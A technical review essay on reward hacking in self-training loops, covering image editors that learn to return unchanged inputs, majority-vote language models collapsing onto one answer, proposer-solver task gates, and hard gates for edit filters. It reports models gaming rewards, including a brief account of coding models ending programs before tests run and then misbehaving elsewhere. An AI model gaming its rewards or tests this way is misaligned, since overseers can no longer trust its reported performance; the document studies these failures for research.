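The first penalty applies when the background changes by more than a tolerance τ⁺, and the second applies when the edited region changes by less than a margin τ⁻. The second was necessary because the first alone tended to make the editor too cautious. With both penalties, Qwen-Image-Edit's editing score rose to 7.75 and its PSNR rose by 2.8 decibels over the original.

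Wu and colleagues also report gains on two similarity measures they had not used in training, and treat these as confirmation that preservation had improved, but an editor that copied its input would have gained on them too. The better evidence against copying is that the editing score also rose and that people ranked the version with both penalties first. For FLUX.1 Kontext, the judge model still scored Edit-R1 higher (7.11 against 6.94), but people preferred the version with both penalties (average rank 1.6 against 2.6).

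A more accurate judge of preservation would help with the damage that these judges miss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreserveReward*, trained one that agreed with human preferences in 84.7% of pairs on a benchmark for judging edits. The judge that Zhao and colleagues had built agreed in 53.7%, only slightly better than a coin toss. (In their own tests it had come within 0.73 points of human marks for preservation, on average, on a five-point scale.)

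Li and colleagues then used their judge's preservation scores as a reward to train an editor, Qwen-Image-2.1. Its average score for avoiding unintended changes rose from 8.86 to 8.99 out of 10 on GEdit-Bench. An editor that returned every input untouched should score close to 10, so this one had probably not learned to just copy its input. But after training, Li and colleagues measured only preservation and used example pictures to show how well the editor carried out the requested edits, so they could have missed a tendency to make fainter edits.

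The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw came from how the reward combined preservation with execution. A copy of the input does preserve everything, so full marks for preservation were correct, and more accurate scoring would not have prevented the collapse.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the term formally. Their definition concerns a pair of reward functions and a set of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions or outputs. Write J₁(π) for the expected proxy reward of policy π and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

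J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Replacing π with π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning two rooms is better. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, a worse result can never score higher than a better one.

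The equal-weight editing reward is hackable in this sense. An editor whose outputs score 0.4 for both execution and preservation gets a reward of 0.4, while an editor that only copies its input gets 0.5. Most users would prefer the imperfect edits to the copies. The repaired reward is also hackable, because it is higher for a complete but destructive edit than for a careful half-finished one.

Almost every proxy is hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the general result that, if developers can adjust a policy slightly in every direction, two rewards that are not constant can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's expected reward is a sum over outcomes, weighted by how often the policy produces each one. Unless the two rewards agree up to scale, some small change in those frequencies will raise one sum and lower the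 other. (With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, as in the attic and bedroom case.) Calling a reward hackable therefore means only that a failure is possible, not that it happened in a particular run.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by two conditions, both relative to the base policy that existed before the run. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's outputs, which rules out rewards that never made sense. Optimising the proxy must also leave the true reward lower than it was under the base policy, so mediocre progress does not count as hacking.

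None of the editing papers reports the correlation that the first condition requires. The correlation is still plausible, because each reward measured something that matters in an edit and that the original editors often got wrong. The table gives the evidence for the other conditions.

| Training run | Did the proxy rise? | Did the true objective fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, equal weights | Not shown for the total reward | Instruction following fell from 8.15 to 0.94 |
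| Khanna and colleagues, product similarity | Closely related similarity scores rose from 0.879 to 0.954 and from 0.695 to 0.880 | The mark that includes instruction following fell from 8.16 to 5.39 |
| Wu and colleagues, equal weights | The similarity part rose rapidly | The editing score fell sharply and the edits disappeared |
| Edit-R1 on FLUX.1 Kontext | A related judge's score rose from 6.29 to 7.11 | The average human rank worsened from 2.1 to 2.6 |

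The product photographs are the clearest example of copying as reward hacking. Edit-R1 also fits the definition, although its outputs are the opposite of copies and its drop in quality was much smaller. It is the only case where the evidence of a drop came from people rather than another model.

Zhao and colleagues call their editor's collapse severe reward hacking, and it had by far the worst result. But if their judge scored the original editor as highly as the benchmark did, the average edit would have received more than 0.5, and the total reward would have fallen as the editor learned to copy its input. In that case, the editor got stuck in a bad solution that the reward had made easy to reach.

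Whether the equal-weight run counts as reward hacking depends on how the definition is worded. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition set by Laidlaw and colleagues in terms of the policy that maximises the proxy. With an accurate judge, a perfect edit maximises the equal-weight reward, so this reward would not meet the condition for reward hacking. Under product similarity, a copy already earns the maximum. Skalse and colleagues avoid assuming that training finds the best policy, since in practice it often doesn't, so their approach suits the equal-weight run better.

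The red shirt example shows how reward hacking differs from other failures. Ranking the photograph of the player above a clean picture of the shirt is a scoring error, whether or not anyone trains on the score. An editor may also return the photograph because it never learned to isolate objects, as Qwen-Image-Edit did before Thawkar and colleagues trained it. The photograph is evidence of a learned exploit only if training on the score made the editor return such pictures more often. Showing this requires comparing the same editor before and after training, using a measure that detects whether the edit took place.

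Scoring errors can also harm an editor without creating an exploit. When Li and colleagues used the judge from Zhao and colleagues as the reward for Qwen-Image-2.1, the editor's preservation score on one benchmark fell from 3.67 to 3.41 out of 5, even though the judge was supposed to measure preservation. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues trained their editor with an Edit-R1 reward, its overall score fell from 7.54 to 4.06. Its image quality also fell, from 7.86 to 5.05, which does not look like copying. They blame noisy scores, but their setup may have contributed, because a published editor trained with Edit-R1 scored 7.76 on the same benchmark.

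### Laziness, bad design and intent

An editor that returns its input does so because training made copies more likely. Under a different reward, the same starting model improved. Zhao and colleagues call such an editor "lazy" (their quotation marks), but laziness means avoiding effort, and the editor normally runs the same number of denoising steps whether or not it changes the picture.

These rewards are badly designed, but that doesn't rule out reward hacking, which requires both a flaw in the reward and training that exploits it. The flaw can also be hard to see beforehand. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. In one of their examples, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow as long as people drive as they usually do. Similarly, product similarity is a reasonable way to compare the outputs of an editor that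 always changes the background and sometimes garbles the label, but not once the editor stops changing the background.

The objection is strongest against the product reward, which left out the user's request and so rewarded exactly what the editor produced, a copy. Laidlaw and colleagues accept that some rewards are too poor for the term "reward hacking" to apply. Their example is a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by −1, which nobody would expect to give good results. The equal-weight reward is much harder to dismiss this way, because it included both things an edit needs, in an obvious combination, and researchers who specialise in editing rewards tried it first.

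Calling this reward hacking does not imply that the editor intended to cheat or was aware of the reward, because the definitions refer only to policies and expected rewards. Skalse and colleagues include cases where intent is impossible, such as an electronic circuit, designed by an evolutionary program, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The editors also did not interfere with the scoring program. That would be reward tampering, which Skalse and colleagues treat as a special case of reward hacking.

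There is some evidence that learning to exploit a reward can affect a language model's behaviour elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Their models regularly learned tricks such as ending a program before its tests could run, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test about framing a colleague, but in at most 5.5% on each of the three other tests reported for it. Zhao, Khanna, Wu, Li and their colleagues measured image quality and did not test whether an editor that learns to copy its input also changes in other ways.

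### A flaw that training did not exploit

A flawed reward does not always lead to hacking. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven failed attempts to produce hacking with GRPO. In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word and learns after each guess which letters are correct and which are in the right position. The experimenter trained a half-billion-parameter language model on proxies that rewarded these clues. The true objective was to solve the puzzle in as few guesses as possible.

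At first, exploiting the proxy by chasing clues instead of solving the puzzle would have gained only about 0.03 to 0.04 points per game, and several models became better players. One solved 68.0% of its games after training, up from 57.5% before. The experimenter then gave extra credit for correct letters in the wrong position and added up the rewards over all guesses, so that longer games scored more. With these changes, a realistic exploit scored about 3.2 to 3.4 points, compared with about 2.0 to 2.1 for solving the puzzle quickly.

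Even this did not produce a lasting exploit. Between the 60th and 80th of 100 training groups, the average game lengthened to six guesses and the training reward rose to 2.75, but by the end they had fallen to 3.75 guesses and 1.73. The experimenter then removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but that did not produce hacking either. The model had already come across the exploit, since its longer games received higher rewards even before this training began.

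Copying is probably easier to learn than the Wordle exploit. An editor can learn it gradually by making its edits fainter, and a typical edit already reproduces most of the source. To exploit its reward, the Wordle model had to avoid the answer for several turns while still choosing words that earned clues. But the Wordle testbed used one small model, one game and one random seed, so we can't tell from it how often flawed rewards are harmless.

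The experimenter also tried filtered fine-tuning, in which the model played 12 games for each of 120 words and then trained on the three with the highest total reward. This lowered the model's average proxy score from 0.391 to 0.365 and its true score from 0.253 to 0.172. Selecting by total reward favours long games, and the model seems to have learned to play longer without earning more from each guess.

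The model was capable of the exploit, though. The experimenter wrote a program that chased clues for the first four or five guesses and then tried to solve the puzzle, and fine-tuned the model on 12,000 of the program's moves. The proxy score rose from 0.390 to 0.527, while the true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. The model solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0%, but took longer to do so. Anyone tracking only the share of games solved would have recorded an improvement.

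## What repeating the loop does to a small scoring error

If a filter accepts unchanged images slightly more often than real edits, one round of training on its selections does limited damage. In a repeated loop, though, the updated editor generates the next round's candidates, so the error compounds.

Suppose an editor returns only valid edits and no-ops, in shares v and n. The filter accepts a fraction A of the valid edits and a fraction B of the no-ops, so the accepted set contains them in the proportion vA to nB. If training makes the editor reproduce the accepted set exactly, the odds of a valid edit in the next round are

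v′ / n′ = (v / n) × (A / B)

and after k rounds the original odds have been multiplied by (A / B)ᵏ.

For example, suppose 40% of the outputs are valid edits and 60% are no-ops, and the filter accepts 60% of the valid edits and 80% of the no-ops. The odds of a valid edit start at 2 to 3, and each round multiplies them by 0.75.

| Round | Valid share of the editor's outputs | Share of outputs the filter accepts |
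|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 72.0% |
| 1 | 33% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 27% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 17% | 76.5% |

The editor produces more of what the filter accepts, so the acceptance rate rises even as the editor gets worse. A developer who tracked only that rate would think the editor was improving slowly and steadily.

The speed of the decline depends only on A / B, the acceptance rate for valid edits divided by the rate for no-ops. At a ratio of 0.75, the odds of a valid edit halve about every 2.4 rounds, and at 0.95 they halve about every 13.5. A stricter filter doesn't help if it halves both acceptance rates, because the ratio stays the same. If the filter accepts 60% of valid edits and 10% of no-ops, the ratio is 6, and the valid share rises from 40% to 80% after one round and 96% after two.

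Some loops keep the best-scoring candidate instead of everything that passes. With two candidates per instruction, and a probability q that a valid edit outscores a no-op, the new valid share is

v′ = v² + 2v(1 − v)q

because the winner is valid if both candidates are, or if one is and it scores higher. The AUCs that Thawkar and colleagues measured against no-ops can stand in for q. Starting from 40%, their full reward (0.461) would bring the valid share down to about 33% in four rounds, and the version without rubric checks (0.317) to about 12%. These are rough estimates of what the scores would do without the gate.

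### Where real loops depart from the formula

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out a more general version. In their model someone picks one of K generated samples, choosing sample x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r is a reward. Training on the picks multiplies the probability of each output by a selection weight H:

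pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x)

As K grows, H(x) approaches e^r(x) divided by its average over the model's outputs. Each round then multiplies the odds between two outputs by e raised to the difference in their rewards, so the ratio of 0.75 in the example corresponds to a reward difference of 0.29 in the no-op's favour. Selection is milder when K is smaller; with two candidates and the same reward difference, the first round multiplies the odds by about 0.86.

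Ferbach and colleagues proved that such a loop raises the average of e^r every round until only the highest-reward outputs the original model could produce are left. Their paper's title calls this optimising human preferences, which is right if r measures those preferences. If r is a proxy reward, the theorem implies that the loop optimises the proxy.

They also tested the effect on a generator of small pictures in ten classes, including aeroplanes. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier labelled with more confidence. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Over repeated rounds, the mix of classes became more uneven.

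The theory assumes that the model imitates the selected data exactly and, in its simplest form, trains on nothing else. Developers often mix in other data, and this can stop the decline. In the example, if half of every round's training data comes from the original editor's outputs, the valid share settles at about 34%. Correct pairs made by people help more. For these acceptance rates, the valid share settles at four times the share of correct pairs in the training data, up to 100%, so one correct pair in ten holds it at 40% and one in four is enough to eliminate the no-ops eventually. (This treats a correct pair for one instruction as useful for all of them, which is generous.)

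When Ferbach and colleagues trained on a mix of one-third selected images and two-thirds real ones, the classes stayed about equally common and the average reward still rose. Their proof that the model stays close to the reference data requires selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the mix, where K is the number of candidates, so less than a quarter for four candidates. A small amount of real data may not be enough. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attacker steered the selection, and adding a limited amount of real data did not undo the effect.

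Developers can also keep the model close to an earlier version. In reinforcement learning, they often do this by subtracting a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales them. If the reference is always the original model, the odds can change only by a fixed factor, however long the training runs. But if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the factor applies again every round. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of selection with large K give the same result as a single penalised optimisation with β = 1/t, so each extra round weakens the effective penalty.

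Restarting from the original weights, as Zelikman and colleagues did, protects less than it appears to, because the newest model still generates the training data and passes on its shifted proportions. If training reproduced those proportions exactly, the starting weights would make no difference.

In practice imitation is only partial. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, where a single update moves the model only part of the way towards the distribution that the reward favours. If every round in the example covered half the distance, the valid share would still fall, but to 28% after four rounds instead of 17%.

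The acceptance rates can also change, which the formula does not account for. An editor may learn to make fainter edits that pass more often than its early failures did, and the decline then speeds up. Thawkar and colleagues' main result covers only one round, so the evidence on long loops comes mostly from language models.

### Agreement without correctness

Shafayat et al. rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, so the answer being rewarded could change during training. He et al. show that fully optimising this reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) each round. Repetition therefore strengthens whichever answer is already the most common, whether it is correct or wrong.

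Rewarding agreement works well for a while. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, the model scored roughly twice as high as before training. On two of the sets, rewarding agreement worked about as well as training against known answers.

On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then fell steeply as the agreement reward jumped. The researchers found that the outputs had become strings of nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The model had learned to maximize the agreement reward, which is highest when all the answers are identical.

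*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model, trained on science questions by majority vote, that correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. All its attempts ended in 0, so each matched the majority and received a reward of 1. The model could evidently still do the science, which is a reason to check intermediate work as well as final answers when diagnosing a collapse.

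Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they used accuracy on a small labelled set, 1% of DAPO, to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Second, they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which avoided the collapse over three passes through the data. This worked even when they chose the problems by how often the model's own answers agreed, which needs no labels. Third, they computed the majority answers once, with the original model, and kept them fixed. Training was stable and reached similar accuracy. The model can't change fixed labels by changing its answers, so answering 0 to everything earns a reward only on problems where the original model's majority answer was 0.

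### When the collapse comes

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model, and varied the training settings. Nearly all the runs eventually declined. Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The researchers attribute the timing of the collapse mainly to what the model knew beforehand. In one comparison, a base model's reward almost never agreed with the true answers by step 200, while agreement stayed above 80% for a related model already fine-tuned on worked solutions. A base model from the Llama family failed by step 40. Their claim that engineering choices don't determine the timing is a little too strong, because batch size and the number of attempts per problem clearly affected it in their own tests. However, seven models collapsed in a fairly consistent order across settings,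 and those that lasted longer also gained more from training on known answers.

Other self-generated rewards failed differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetitive text, because such text is highly predictable.

The size of the training set also mattered. He et al. gave every run 600 updates and varied only the number of distinct problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. They also trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confidently wrong on those problems, but its scores on separate tests improved. Evidently, the errors caused by wrong rewards on a few isolated problems need not carry over to other problems.

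Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of size. In his simplified model each problem i has two possible answers, with log-odds

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ sets how strongly the shared part counts. The shared part could be a habit such as preferring a particular number. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, while v collects the signal from every problem. Two processes therefore race. Individual problems settle on their own answers, more slowly the more of them there are, and meanwhile a small common bias feeds on itself as long as most problems are undecided. Above a critical number of problems the bias wins and every problem gets the same answer.

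In a small network, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the shared direction, and restoring that direction brought the collapse back. His theory could rank runs by their risk of collapse, but its yes-or-no predictions were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when a majority vote can replace real verification. This depends on whether the errors have a component in common, because errors that differ from question to question tend to cancel when training averages over a batch, while shared errors add up.

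In Ding's model, the problems initially pull in different directions, and random noise has to tip the balance. In image editing, by contrast, returning the input is the same behaviour whatever the instruction, and a score that overvalues preservation rewards it on every photograph. Training would therefore push the editor towards copying from the first update. Ding did not study image editors, so this is an inference from his mechanism, but it fits the editors that Zhao, Khanna, Wu and their colleagues saw converge on copying.

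Chance also matters, especially when two outputs start out almost equally likely. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied majority-vote training on multiple-choice questions and found that noise in a few early samples can decide which answer wins. In one simulated example, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the time. The researchers continued training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached a probability of 95%, and that answer stayed ahead in all of them. The odds formula describes the average loop, but a particular loop can lock in an error that a rerun would have avoided.

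*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for loops in which the selector's preferences drift towards what the model produces. Without outside data, whichever output begins with a large enough lead takes over. Adding enough outside data in every round makes the loop reach the same end state wherever it starts.

### A gate on tasks

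All these loops took their problems from existing collections. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which the model also writes the problems. They asked whether stability depends more on the reward or on which problems enter the training data.

One 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, served as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver tried 16 times to predict what the program would print. The gate ran each program twice and admitted the task to the training pool only if both runs finished and printed the same thing. With the gate off, any task in a readable format entered the pool.

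The solver and the proposer could each have a reward based on the program's real output or on the model's own claims. Under the first kind, the solver earned 1 for matching the real output. Under the second, each answer earned the fraction of the 16 attempts that agreed with it. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, which encouraged hard tasks. Success meant matching the real output under the first kind of reward and the proposer's claimed output under the second.

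Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations on Python and repeated them in a 15-operator control language whose programs always produce a single whole number. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the control test.

| Gate | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python accuracy | Control-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
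| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Rewarding agreement alone lowered Python accuracy by at most four points when the gate was on. Without the gate, even a solver trained on real outputs lost almost all its ability, and performance also collapsed on two other programming tests.

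The ungated runs failed for different reasons. In runs where the solver had a ground-truth reward, the proposer began writing programs whose output depends on random ordering, how a computer displays decimals, or side effects. The "real output" of such a program is partly arbitrary, so matching it teaches the solver nothing. In the control language, which can't express such programs, the two solvers with a ground-truth reward stayed near their starting accuracy.

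Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate prevents collapse whatever the reward, and that no reward prevents it without the gate. Their data support this for Python, though they did not test a gated solver with a ground-truth reward and a proposer judged by its own claims. In the control language, however, a ground-truth reward prevented collapse without a gate. The gains there are also less certain than the collapses. The test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The gated runs' scores of 0.60 to 0.63 are therefore not far outside the noise around 0.53, while a fall to 0.18 is far outside it.

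### Why agreement rewards bad tasks

Under an agreement reward, the solver earned more on corrupted tasks, which it couldn't solve, than on clean ones once it had settled on stock answers. If 12 of 16 attempts at a clean task give the correct answer, each of the 12 earns 0.75, but if all 16 attempts at a corrupted task give the same meaningless answer, each earns 1.

Pu and colleagues measured the problem as the difference between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy. In the ungated runs with an agreement reward, this gap reached almost 1, its maximum, within about 200 steps. By then, nearly all the answers agreed with each other and were wrong. GRPO cannot recover from this state because equal rewards provide no learning signal.

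Surprisingly, among the ungated runs with an agreement reward, the one whose proposer was judged by real outputs collapsed faster. The researchers attribute this to the proposer's focus on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver could most easily reach a consensus. The real outputs did not help the solver because they affected only the proposer's reward, which was higher when the solver was wrong.

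This explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that agreement comes most easily on ambiguous tasks. Perhaps clean tasks help a consensus form and broken tasks earn the most reward once it exists, but the experiments do not separate the two stages. The evidence is also a comparison of speed between two runs that ended at nearly the same value (0.002 and 0.007). In the control language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. The speed-up in the Python runs may be real, but it is the paper's least secure finding.

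### Letting some bad tasks through

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate had to be by letting it admit each failing program with a fixed probability, called the leak rate. In these runs, both roles relied on the model's own claims.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python test barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Python accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%. At 40%, a broader average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value (0.329 against 0.313), and it fell below that value only at 70%. Someone who checked only the broad average would have missed the model's almost complete failure at the task it was training on, much as the average of three marks nearly hid the copying in the product-photograph experiment.

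The share of bad tasks in the training pool depends on both the gate's leak rate and the proportion of proposed programs that are broken. With a 5% leak rate, about 5% of the pool is broken if half the proposed programs are broken, but 31% is broken if nine in ten are. Contamination can therefore rise without any change in the gate if the proposer gets worse.

The odds formula assumes that the model imitates what the gate admits. On that assumption, even a 40% leak should look safe, since the gate then admits sound tasks 2.5 times as readily as broken ones. Theory of noisy verifiers with a fixed set of tasks also predicts learning at that level. But the proposer in this loop learned from its own reward, which counts a broken program as a success when the solver contradicts the proposer's claim. The gate could therefore keep most broken tasks out of the pool without the proposer learning to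 write fewer.

Pu and colleagues also checked whether a leak does less harm once training has stabilised. They kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then opened it to 5%. The model scored 0.420 at step 450, compared with 0.674 under a strict gate, and 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686. Both scores are much lower than the 0.668 from leaking 5% throughout. Nothing in the mechanism explains why a later leak should hurt more, so individual runs probably vary a good deal, and the thresholds of 5%, 20% and 40% should be treated as approximate. The strict gate did best in every comparison, but it left the loop with fewer and fewer new tasks.

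### Filtering tasks and filtering outputs

The finding that a strict gate made almost any reward safe does not carry over directly to image editing. The gate in this study checks only the tasks, not the solver's answers, while a hard gate for image editing usually takes the instruction as given and checks the edited picture.

Sound tasks probably protected the Python solver because its most common answer to a well-defined program was often correct, so rewarding agreement pushed it in roughly the right direction. Sound instructions don't protect an image editor in this way, because a reward that overvalues preservation still favours copying the input image. A gate on tasks alone would therefore not have prevented the failure of the editor that Zhao and colleagues trained with equal weights, because the gate has to reject the copied images themselves.

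The difference between excluding bad data and only scoring it does apply here. An agreement reward gave broken tasks the maximum score, as a preservation score does with unchanged photographs, and a filter that removed those tasks worked where the reward failed. When the editor learns by imitating the accepted pictures, filtering outputs also has a more direct effect than filtering tasks, because each no-op the gate rejects lowers B in the odds formula and therefore the share of no-ops in the next round.

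Editing loops that write their own instructions could use a gate on tasks as well as a gate on outputs. Suppose the loop generates an instruction to remove a dog from a photograph with no dog in it. The correct answer is then the unchanged photograph. An output gate that rejects every copy will reject it and may accept a picture in which something else has been removed. A task gate would have discarded the instruction before it reached the editor.

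## How a hard gate rejects unchanged and wrong edits

A score that combines preservation and execution in one number can favour a failed edit even when the edit isn't a copy of the source. For example, given two edits for the same instruction, it can rank one that barely makes the requested change but leaves everything else intact above one that makes the change but somewhat disturbs the rest of the picture.

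| | Failed edit | Valid edit |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Preservation | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.650 | 0.575 |
| Geometric mean | 0.577 | 0.574 |
| Execution of at least 0.40? | No | Yes |

The failed edit wins clearly on the arithmetic mean and narrowly on the geometric mean, which is the square root of execution times preservation. The geometric mean is stricter, but a candidate with half the execution score and twice the preservation score still gets the same result. Requiring an execution score of at least 0.40 removes the failed edit before the averages are compared.

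Giving execution more weight doesn't solve the problem in general. In the arithmetic mean, the valid edit wins once execution has more than about 62% of the weight. But a failed edit with 0.39 for execution and 1.00 for preservation would still beat a valid one with 0.41 and 0.30 unless execution had more than 97% of the weight, and by then preservation would hardly count. Setting a minimum for the combined score is also weak, because a candidate with perfect preservation can reach a geometric mean of 0.30 with an execution score of only 0.09.

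A ranking also produces a winner from any batch, so if all four candidates are copies of the source, the best-scoring copy becomes the training target. A hard gate rejects all four copies, and the batch produces no target.

A non-compensatory rule doesn't let a strength offset a failure. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives an example of why such rules are useful, in which a language model has to name the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup. The model correctly identifies Qatar, wrongly states that its capital is Dubai, and answers "Dubai". The answer follows from the previous step and the text reads well, so a single quality score may be high. Separate scores for logic and factual accuracy would show the error.

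### The checks for the red shirt

The gate that Thawkar and colleagues built starts from the specification that the Planner writes along with the instruction. The specification lists the type of edit, the objects involved, the region to change, what the result must and must not show, and what should stay the same. Fixed templates turn these entries into short prompts, and the Critic measures how well the source and edited images match each prompt.

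The table shows how the checks would apply to "isolate the red shirt". The minimums come from the paper's list of settings, which labels two of them just "edit" (0.40) and "preservation" (0.20). These are presumably the minimums for the comparison with other instructions and for general preservation, respectively.

| Check | What it measures in this example | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Source grounding | Whether the original photograph contains a red shirt | 0.42 |
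| Required new state | Support for a complete red shirt on a clean background, and the gain in that support | 0.45 |
| Forbidden old state | Whether the player and the surrounding scene have gone | 0.42 |
| Contrast with wrong instructions | Whether the image moved towards this instruction more than towards incorrect alternatives | 0.40 |
| Comparison of states | Whether the image fits the required result better than the old state or a wrong edit | 0.35 |
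| Named content | Whether the shirt itself looks the same as before | 0.30 |
| General preservation | How much of the source's meaning and visual detail remains | 0.20 |
| Validity | Whether the size and location of the change are plausible | 0.50 |

Source grounding depends only on the photograph and the instruction, so all the candidates for an instruction pass or fail it together. It therefore works as a gate on tasks and should discard instructions such as removing a dog from a photograph that has no dog.

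The check for the forbidden old state is necessary because the photograph of the player contains a red shirt, so it may get considerable support for the required result, especially if the encoder responds more to the shirt than to the background. The Critic checks both that support for the old state has fallen and that it is low after the edit. An edit that only makes the player a little fainter could reduce this support while leaving the player visible.

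The gate is less strict about preservation than about execution. A correct picture of the shirt on a white background has lost most of the original photograph, so a high minimum for general preservation would reject it. The check on named content covers only what should survive, which here is the shirt.

The validity check most directly targets edits that change nothing. The Critic compares the source and the output in the editor's internal image format and marks where they differ by more than a set amount. It lowers the score if the change is too small, if it covers an unexpected share of the picture, or if the whole picture has drifted. Nobody supplies the correct region, and Thawkar and colleagues point out that the marked area is only an estimate of what changed.

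For object isolation, the Critic also runs two simple programs that measure the purity of the background and the completeness of the object. These can catch failures that embeddings miss. For example, a photograph of a player on a pitch would normally have little white around its border, even if its embedding closely matched a description of a shirt. Border whiteness averaged 0.208 for outputs that the evaluation judge scored at least 4 out of 5, and 0.014 for outputs it scored at most 2.

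### From checks to a training target

The gate multiplies a series of pass/fail results:

G = 1[u₁ ≥ τ₁] × 1[u₂ ≥ τ₂] × … × 1[√(EP) ≥ τ]

Each u is the score on a check that applies to the edit, and the τ beside it is that check's minimum. The symbol 1[ ] equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so one failure makes G zero. E is the geometric mean of the four checks on the requested change (required state, forbidden state, contrast and comparison of states), and P is the geometric mean of the two preservation checks. The final reward is

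R = G√(EP)

The next table uses invented scores and the minimums above, with 0.30 for the combined score. The four candidates are the unchanged photograph, a photograph in which the player's shirt has turned blue, a smeared picture of the red shirt on white, and a clean picture of the red shirt on white.

| Check | Untouched photograph | Blue shirt | Smeared shirt | Clean shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
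| Source grounding | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Required new state | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Forbidden old state | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Contrast with wrong instructions | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Comparison of states | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Named content | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| General preservation | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Validity | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
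| Combined score, √(EP) | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Gate | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Without the gate, the untouched photograph would rank first, and all four candidates would meet the minimum combined score. The gate rejects the untouched photograph for four reasons: the required result is missing, the player is still there, the image fits the old state best, and almost nothing has changed. The photograph does pass the check that contrasts the edit with wrong instructions, because an unchanged image moves towards none of them.

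The blue shirt is a wrong edit and correctly fails that contrast, because the image has moved towards "make the shirt blue". The smeared shirt is a corrupted edit that passes every check on the requested change. Only the check on named content rejects it, although the completeness program might also reject it if part of the shirt were missing.

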